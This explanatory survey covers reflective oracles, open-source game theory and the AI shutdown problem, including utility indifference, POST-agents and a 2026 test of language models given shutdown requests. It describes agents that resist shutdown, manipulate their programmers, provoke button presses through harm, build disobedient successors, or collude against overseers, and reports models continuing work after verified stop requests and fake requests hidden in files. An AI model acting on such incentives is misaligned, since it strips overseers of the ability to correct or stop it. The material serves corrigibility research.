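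In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the proof assistant Lean to check the theory of proof-based programs with limited resources, and extended the theory to programs that have only partial information about each other. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information led to more cooperation. They saw a risk in this because some methods for overseeing AI systems rely on the systems to challenge or evaluate one another, and the systems might instead cooperate against the people who depend on them.

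Language models can also read an opponent's code, but they predict its behavior without proving anything. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. An agent that relies on such predictions loses FairBot's guarantee, since an opponent could exploit the model's errors. In a separate experiment, though, agents instructed to write deceptive programs did not do much better than their opponents.

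### Reflective oracles

A proof search can't help the players in Matching Pennies, because for any pair of definite choices, one player would do better by switching. Game theory usually lets players choose at random, with probabilities suited to the game, but it also treats them as special objects that a game's description must list separately. Real players are physical objects, like rocks or clouds, and Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that could treat their opponents as ordinary parts of the world.

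They introduced a device called a reflective oracle. Let M be a program that can toss coins and consult the oracle O, and that is certain to finish with output 0 or 1. For any fraction r between 0 and 1, the query O(M, r) asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than r. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every such query:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than r, then O(M, r) = 1.
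- If M outputs 1 with probability less than r, then O(M, r) = 0.

If the probability is exactly r, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities. A program can find M's output probability to any precision by querying the oracle with different values of r, but it can never confirm that the probability is exactly r.

This small gap is enough to avoid paradox. Consider the program M = 1 − O(M, 0.5), which queries the oracle for its own more likely output and outputs the opposite. If M were more likely to output 1, the oracle would answer 1 and M would output 0, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out M being more likely to output 0. The oracle must therefore give each answer half the time, so M also outputs 0 and 1 equally often.

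Showing that one oracle can answer every query consistently takes more work. The proof uses an infinite table that lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and that each program outputs 1. Fallenstein and colleagues defined which tables may replace any given table. A program's new entry depends on its first step. If the program tosses a fair coin, for example, its new entry is the average of the old entries for the two programs it could turn into. For a query about a program and a threshold r, the new entry is 1 if the program's old entry is above r, 0 if it is below r, and anything from 0 to 1 if it is exactly r. A table that may replace itself describes a reflective oracle.

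Such a table exists by a generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, the theorem John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria. The generalization requires that any weighted average of two permissible replacement tables also be permissible. This condition holds because the oracle may give any mixture of answers in borderline cases.

### An agent made from one oracle call

With a reflective oracle, it takes only one query to build an agent that maximizes expected utility. Suppose the agent can take action 0 or action 1, and let u(0) and u(1) be the utilities of the outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Define a program E that simulates the world once with each action and then outputs 1 with probability

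[u(1) − u(0) + 1] / 2.

E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent therefore takes the action O(E, 1/2). If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may return either. The simulated world can contain other agents of the same kind without causing an endless loop, because each of them also makes only one oracle call.

In Matching Pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Suppose the first player chooses action 1 with probability p and the second with probability q. For the first player, action 1 has expected utility q and action 0 has expected utility 1 − q, so its program E outputs 1 with probability [q − (1 − q) + 1] / 2 = q. The second player wins when the choices differ, so its program outputs 1 with probability 1 − p.

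If q were greater than 1/2, the oracle would make the first player choose action 1, so p would be 1. The second player's program would then never output 1, so q would be 0, a contradiction. If q were less than 1/2, p would be 0 and q would be 1, another contradiction. So q must be 1/2. The same reasoning applied to the second player shows that p must be 1/2.

These are the probabilities in the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that in any game between finitely many such agents, the oracle meets its two conditions for the agents' queries if and only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium of the game also arises from some reflective oracle. The randomness in the players' strategies comes from the oracle's answers.

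The agents follow causal decision theory, which judges an action by the effects it causes and treats the other players' choices as independent of it. They therefore defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, even though two FairBots would cooperate. Critch considered two FairBots that run in separate rooms and print their choices at the same moment. What one prints cannot affect the other, so causal decision theory recommends defecting. Critch replied that no program can defect while a FairBot cooperates with it, so the extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator is not available. This reply is convincing when the opponent bases its choice on a proof about one's own code, but it doesn't weaken the case for defecting against other opponents.

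### Learning in a world that contains equals

The agents above start with a correct model of the world. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, by Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, applies reflective oracles to agents that have to learn. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method for predicting a sequence of data. It considers every program that might be generating the sequence, gives shorter programs more weight, and adjusts the weights as data arrive. But no program can carry out the method exactly, so the method is not among its own hypotheses, and it may fail in a world that contains another predictor like itself. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why ordinary oracles don't fix this. If the hypotheses can use some deterministic oracle, the best predictor needs a more powerful one, and if the hypotheses can use that oracle too, the predictor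 needs one more powerful still.

With a reflective oracle, the best predictor is one of the hypotheses. This requires a broader definition of the oracle, because some hypotheses are programs that may never finish. The oracle must answer 1 if a program M outputs 1 with probability greater than r, and 0 if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − r. In effect, it splits the probability that M never finishes between the two outputs, so every program yields a complete set of predictions.

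Kusum also showed that the reflective predictor can learn a pattern that covers only part of the data. For example, every second bit might repeat the one before it, while the remaining bits follow no computable rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn such a pattern, but a normalized version succeeds.

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, uses Solomonoff induction to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. A reflective version can consider worlds that contain other agents as powerful as itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the reflective version an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to agents that are part of their environment. Its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how such an agent would handle improvements to itself.

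### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game indefinitely. Each player starts with beliefs about how the others will play, updates them as the game goes on, and always chooses the best response. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition they called a grain of truth. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

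It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain the best response to any beliefs about their members. One example, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The class loses this property if one adds "tit for tat", which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

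In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used the class of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. This class contains every ordinary computable strategy, as well as best responses to beliefs about the class itself. A player who does not know the rules of the game may never learn to play well if it only follows its beliefs, because it may avoid experiments that could do permanent damage. The paper therefore used Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if the hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Players who do this converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game.

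The 2015 proof that reflective oracles exist gave no method for constructing one. Leike and colleagues described an algorithm whose guesses converge to the answers of a reflective oracle, though one can never tell how close the current guesses are. At stage k, it gives rough answers to the first k queries and runs the programs for k steps to check that the answers don't violate the oracle's conditions. It then looks for finer answers that agree with the rough ones. This result implies that a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle.

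In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, which concerns players who follow their beliefs without Thompson sampling. They supplied the missing proof for games that repeat indefinitely and whose rules the players know. In Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing each side about half the time, even though their method of reasoning doesn't require them to randomize.

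Earlier work had suggested that this was impossible. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that if each payoff in a game like Matching Pennies is changed by a tiny random amount, the players will almost never be exactly indifferent between their actions. They therefore won't randomize, and they cannot all be both rational and good at predicting one another. Wyeth and colleagues answered that their own result excludes payoffs with arbitrary real values. They added that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value, and the convergence depends on this equality.

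It also depends on every player using the same oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle's answers determine which one the agents play, so agents with different oracles could act on different equilibria. Wyeth and colleagues called the shared oracle a critical assumption and found it hard to justify. They suggested, more speculatively, that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. An agent that predicts its own behavior has less of a problem, since it can use one oracle to model both itself and its environment. Wyeth and colleagues used this idea to construct a version of Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them as AIXI does.

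## Designing an agent that accepts shutdown

An agent that maximizes expected utility usually has a reason to resist shutdown, because it expects to achieve less of its goal if it stops running. It also has a reason to keep people from changing its goal, because a future self with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. This holds even if the agent knows that its programmers meant to give it another goal. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked whether anyone could build a powerful agent without these incentives.

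They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. At a minimum, a corrigible agent:

- tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the damage;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, so that any new agent it builds is corrigible too.

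Soares and colleagues rejected the idea of getting this behavior by adding penalties to the utility function for deception, blocking the button and so on, because the agent would still gain from misleading its programmers. It would search for ways to mislead them that the penalty's definition of "deception" missed. Soares and colleagues thought it was a mistake to build a system that would run such a search, even if the search was likely to fail.

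They also rejected the idea of making the agent uncertain about its goal. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction and let it find out what satisfies them. The programmers expect that they can stop it by showing that they are dissatisfied. The agent might instead investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about the instruction to maximize satisfaction, which is where the mistake lies.

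Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later defended uncertainty as a way to make an agent accept shutdown. In their 2017 model, the Off-Switch Game, an AI always defers to a human because it is unsure what the human prefers. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gave two reasons why a real agent might not defer. It might not value learning about human preferences, and even if it did, it might not be certain to learn the right ones.

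### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues studied these incentives in a small model of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent first takes an action a1. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent learns which from an observation o. It then takes a second action a2.

The programmers have two utility functions. U_N describes the agent's normal goal and may contain mistakes, while U_S rewards shutting down. The shutdown problem is to combine them into a single utility function U that meets five desiderata:

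1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if the button stays unpressed and U_S if someone presses it. The trouble is that the agent can then compare the two cases and steer toward the better one. Suppose its default action is worth 10 if the button stays unpressed, and leaves a 0.5 chance of a press. It can also manipulate its programmers, which costs 1 unit of utility and so is worth 9, but lowers the chance of a press to 0.1 or raises it to 0.9. Let c be the utility of shutting down after a press. The expected utilities are:

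| Action | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c |
| Prevent a press | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke a press | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c |

The agent prevents the press if c is below 7.75 and provokes it if c is above 10.25. Provoking a press can be more dangerous than preventing one, because an agent that can't reach the button might deliberately do harm to make people press it. The agent leaves the button alone if c is between the two thresholds, but this range shrinks as the agent gives up less by manipulating the outcome. If it gives up almost nothing, only values of c very close to 10 are safe.

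### Utility indifference

In this example the programmers could set c to 10. But a real agent's prospects change as it acts, so a value that is right at the start will soon be wrong. For instance, an agent that wins the lottery then has much more to lose from shutdown.

Armstrong had already suggested a way around this. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, described a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives or the person, unless it was somehow indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to their model by adding a correction term f(a1) to the shutdown utility:

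- If the button stays unpressed, U = U_N(a1, o, a2).
- If someone presses it, U = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1).

The correction term is

f(a1) = E[U_N | unpressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1],

where E[U_N | unpressed; a1] means the expected value of U_N after action a1, given that nobody presses the button. The first part of f pays the agent what it would have expected without a press. The second part takes away what it expects to get from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same utility in both cases. In the example above, the default action is now worth 10 and manipulation is worth 9, whatever the chance of a press.

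After a press, f is a constant that a2 can't affect, so the agent chooses a2 exactly as a U_S maximizer would, and shuts down. Before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts like a U_N maximizer that is sure nobody will press it. It will not give up even the smallest amount of utility just to change the probability of a press. Soares and colleagues found two serious failures in this design, though it might seem to satisfy all the desiderata except perhaps the fourth.

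### Careless successors and managed news

An indifferent agent won't give up any U_N to keep its successors shutdownable. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that stops the machines when someone presses the button takes slightly more work, so leaving this feature out raises U_N from 10 to 10.01. But if someone presses the button and the machines keep running, U_S is −1,000 instead of 0. With the obedient software, the agent's utility after a press is 0 + (10 − 0) = 10. With the disobedient software, it is −1,000 + (10.01 + 1,000) = 10.01. The correction term cancels the entire loss of 1,000, so the agent leaves the feature out.

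Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a reference site that covered AI alignment, credits Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with an argument of this kind against Armstrong's 2010 proposal. The correction term subtracts U_S, so anything that makes shutdown go worse increases the compensation. An agent that can rewrite its own code has no reason to keep its shutdown function. It might also disable the button by accident if, for example, it needs metal and takes apart a robotic arm that the programmers use to press the button.

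Soares and colleagues traced this failure to a conflict between the fourth and fifth desiderata. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximizer until someone presses the shutdown button can't also make sacrifices to keep shutdown possible. But an agent also shouldn't put preserving shutdown above everything else, because it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

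The other failure comes from the agent's assumption that nobody will press the button. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | unpressed] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

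Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news", after the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates as well as by what it causes. Such an agent could take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes. If it had no access to the button, it might commit itself to destructive acts after any disappointment, so that people would shut it down. If its programmers tended to press the button after events that U_N rates highly, it would have an incentive to change them.

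Max Tegmark, a physicist, asked whether every utility function that makes an agent maximize U_N before a press and U_S afterwards has the same consequences. One of the paper's authors replied that it depends on what "maximize U_N before a press" means. Under the paper's interpretation, that phrase determines every choice the agent makes, so any other utility function that fits it leads to the same bad behavior. Other interpretations are possible, but no proof can show which ones are acceptable.

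### Repairs and the blackmail objection

In Armstrong's original version, the shutdown signal has a tiny chance of failing, and the agent's compensation depends instead on what it would achieve if someone pressed the button but the signal failed. The agent then gains nothing by arranging a press after bad news, provided it can't influence the signal. But it still plans as if the signal will fail, so it is willing to accept terrible bets. For example, it could press its own button and then bet everything it owns, at ten to one, that the signal will fail, even though it would almost certainly lose.

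*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) takes up the broader problem of agents that manipulate how they acquire their values, and adapts the 2010 idea to agents whose utility functions can change. The bad bets may be hard to avoid in any such scheme. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* proves that no agent can robustly and coherently combine a weak form of indifference to shutdown with sensible preferences between bets that don't change the probability of shutdown.

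Soares and colleagues had suggested that reasoning about counterfactuals (what would have happened if the button had been in the other state) might stop the agent from managing the news. In a 2014 online discussion of the paper, a participant called Karl proposed compensating the agent for the U_N it could have earned given what it actually observed. If the coin lands tails, the compensation is 0, so the arm is useless. But this agent still ignores U_S when it chooses a1, so it still builds disobedient machinery.

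Another participant added a fixed weight p for shutdown:

- If the button stays unpressed, U = (1 − p) × U_N + p × (the best U_S available).
- If someone presses it, U = p × U_S + (1 − p) × (the best U_N available).

A value is "available" if the agent could have achieved it by choosing a different a2 after the same observation. The agent chooses a1 as if it will have to shut down with probability p, whatever happens to the button. With p = 0.01, it gains about 0.01 from the disobedient machinery and loses 10, so it writes the obedient software.

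The participant saw a weakness in this when the stakes are high. An agent that thinks it must take over the world to save it might decide that making its army of subagents shutdownable isn't worth the risk of failure. A well-designed U_S could penalize larger failures more heavily, but U_S is already hard to specify. Soares and colleagues had asked what an agent should do if told to shut down halfway through constructing a building. Stopping all the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the building down could require parts of the agent to run for days.

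A MIRI researcher replied with a neater formula that adds the utility from the button's actual state to the utility the agent would have expected if something had forced the button into the other state. It seemed to satisfy all five desiderata, but then someone raised an objection that the discussion calls "Benja's blackmail". Suppose the button is certain to count as pressed, and a stranger offers the agent 2 units of U_N if the button counts as unpressed, in exchange for 1 unit now. The agent will never get anything back, but it accepts because the formula also includes U_N in the imaginary case where the button counts as unpressed, and in that case the agent gains 1 unit overall.

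In a refined version, the imagined change affects only the variable that the agent treats as the state of the button, not what people physically do. The agent then refuses a deal that depends on whether anyone physically presses the button, but accepts one that depends on the variable itself. The researcher conceded this, and thought that making the agent act as if nobody else could base a decision on that variable would be very difficult and an ugly patch.

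Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a related rule that also breaks the causal link between the button and the rest of the world. Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent would misbehave because it assigns little or no probability to the actual world. The blackmail objection is one example of this danger, since anyone who understands how the agent reasons can sell it promises about a situation that will never occur.

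A commenter on the Arbital article questions the whole approach. The commenter had understood corrigibility as a kind of intellectual humility, and says utility indifference addresses only some symptoms of its absence. An agent might not need utility indifference, the commenter suggests, if it handled uncertainty about values soundly or adopted its users' preferences about shutdown. Soares and colleagues also wanted a system that understands it may be flawed, but they said nobody was close to formalizing one.

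### Thornley's theorems and POST-agents

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved three theorems that make the difficulty more general. Under some modest assumptions, an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The second theorem shows that it is hard to design an agent with no preference either way, which would be the natural solution. In Thornley's example, an agent can have a short or a long life and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either, which gives 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer and its preferences are complete, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the pairs, so it has a reason to influence the button in at least 30.

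An agent has complete preferences if, whenever it prefers neither of two options, it is exactly indifferent between them, so the smallest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. The third theorem shows that patience makes such an agent more dangerous, because it will give up more now to prevent a later shutdown. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. It will then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow. But a useful agent needs some patience, so designers can't remove the danger just by making the agent short-sighted.

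Thornley therefore proposed giving up completeness. In the 2025 POST-agents proposal (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories), the agent has preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. "No preference" here means that the agent chooses at random, and still does so if one option is made better. Similarly, someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still pick at random after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint.

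An agent that chose at random between accepting and resisting shutdown would not be safe, but real actions usually change only the probabilities of different lifespans. Thornley showed that an agent that satisfies POST and some other simple conditions maximizes expected utility while ignoring those probabilities. It acts like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die. Such an agent will not give up anything to postpone shutdown, even if its goal is to make paperclips.

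POST is appealing partly because it is simple. Training an agent to avoid all resistance to shutdown would require teaching it which of countless actions count as resistance, and that depends on complicated human preferences. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) tested a training method for POST on agents in simple grid worlds with coins to collect and a button that delayed shutdown. The method gives an agent less reward if it keeps choosing lives of the same length. It worked well, but these worlds offer far fewer ways to avoid shutdown than a capable agent would have.

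POST also leaves part of the 2015 problem unsolved. POST alone gives an agent that won't spend resources to run longer no reason to spend them on keeping its shutdown button working, so the agent would need some other motive to satisfy the fourth desideratum.

### Other designs

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposed giving an agent the goal of shutting itself down. Barriers would stop it from doing so until it had completed its tasks. They argued that shutdown is easier to define than most goals, and that an agent with access to its own off-button would press it, while a paperclip maximizer would gather resources and protect itself. The agent could also serve as a tripwire, since one capable enough to get past the barriers would switch itself off.

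Making an agent seek shutdown is a good answer to the fear that it will resist shutdown, but the approach depends on the barriers between the agent and its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach its button may do harm so that people will press it. A shutdown-seeking agent is in that position while the barriers are up, so its designers must make sure that finishing the task is always easier than frightening the operators into pressing the button.

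Other researchers have looked for designs that work with many different goals. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer to counteract a utility maximizer's incentive to resist changes to its goals, and proved that it works in a model of agents that can reason about preserving their utility functions. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* divides the agent into two subagents, each with a veto over every action. One plans as if something had forced the button to stay unpressed, and the other as if something had forced it down, so neither can gain by influencing the button. But each plans for a case that may not be the real one, so the blackmail objection may apply too.

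More recently, *Corrigibility Transformation* presented a method that turns nearly any goal into a corrigible one without reducing performance. The method uses predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could block changes to its goal without giving anything up. This resembles the part of f(a1) that compensates the agent for what it would have earned without a press. Nayebi (2026) still uses the five desiderata to define corrigibility, and considers corrigibility a more neutral target than trying to specify all human values.

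In a different line of work, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied whether ordinary learning algorithms learn to avoid interruptions. They found that Q-learning, a standard method, does not. It values a situation by the best action available there, so its estimate stays the same even if an operator repeatedly stops the agent from taking that action. As Arbital points out, Q-learning is safe in this way because it can't represent the possibility of interruption, whereas a more general agent could understand that people might switch it off and plan accordingly.

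### How language models respond to shutdown requests

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven language models respond to shutdown requests during long tasks. They inserted the requests into records of partly finished work and asked the models to continue. The records came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and AI. The requests ranged from a plain instruction to stop to a warning that the budget had nearly run out. Each model could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from its authorized operator.

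Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply most often on Terminal-Bench 2, in 3.6% of cases. The rate was 1.4% for the SWE-chat conversations and 0.8% for SWE-bench Verified. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any single model, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 stayed at or below 1.1% on Terminal-Bench 2 and SWE-bench Verified, and never failed to comply on SWE-chat.

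Some models kept working after confirming that a request was genuine. On SWE-chat, this accounted for 61% of the failures. Kimi K3 verified one request and then asked for a delay because its finished work was still "unsubmitted". This looks like the incentive in the 2015 paper, where an agent resists shutdown because stopping would mean achieving less of its task. But a model's stated reason may not be its real one, and the models gave no reason in about half of the failures on SWE-bench Verified.

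The tests also cover only a small part of the shutdown problem. They begin after the request has arrived, so they mainly test the first desideratum. They do not show whether a model would stop people from sending the request, provoke them into sending it, or build a successor that ignores it. These models also have no explicit U_N and U_S to which anyone could add a correction term. The toy model is still useful as a list of behaviors to test, but its theorems don't predict how often a language model will comply.

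The agent in the toy model always knows whether the button has really been pressed, so the model leaves out a difficulty that proved important in practice. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. They also hid unauthorized shutdown requests, which the models should have ignored, in files and query results that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests and Grok 4.6 for 15, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. The models most willing to stop for their operators were also the easiest for an outsider to stop when they had no way to check who sent a request.
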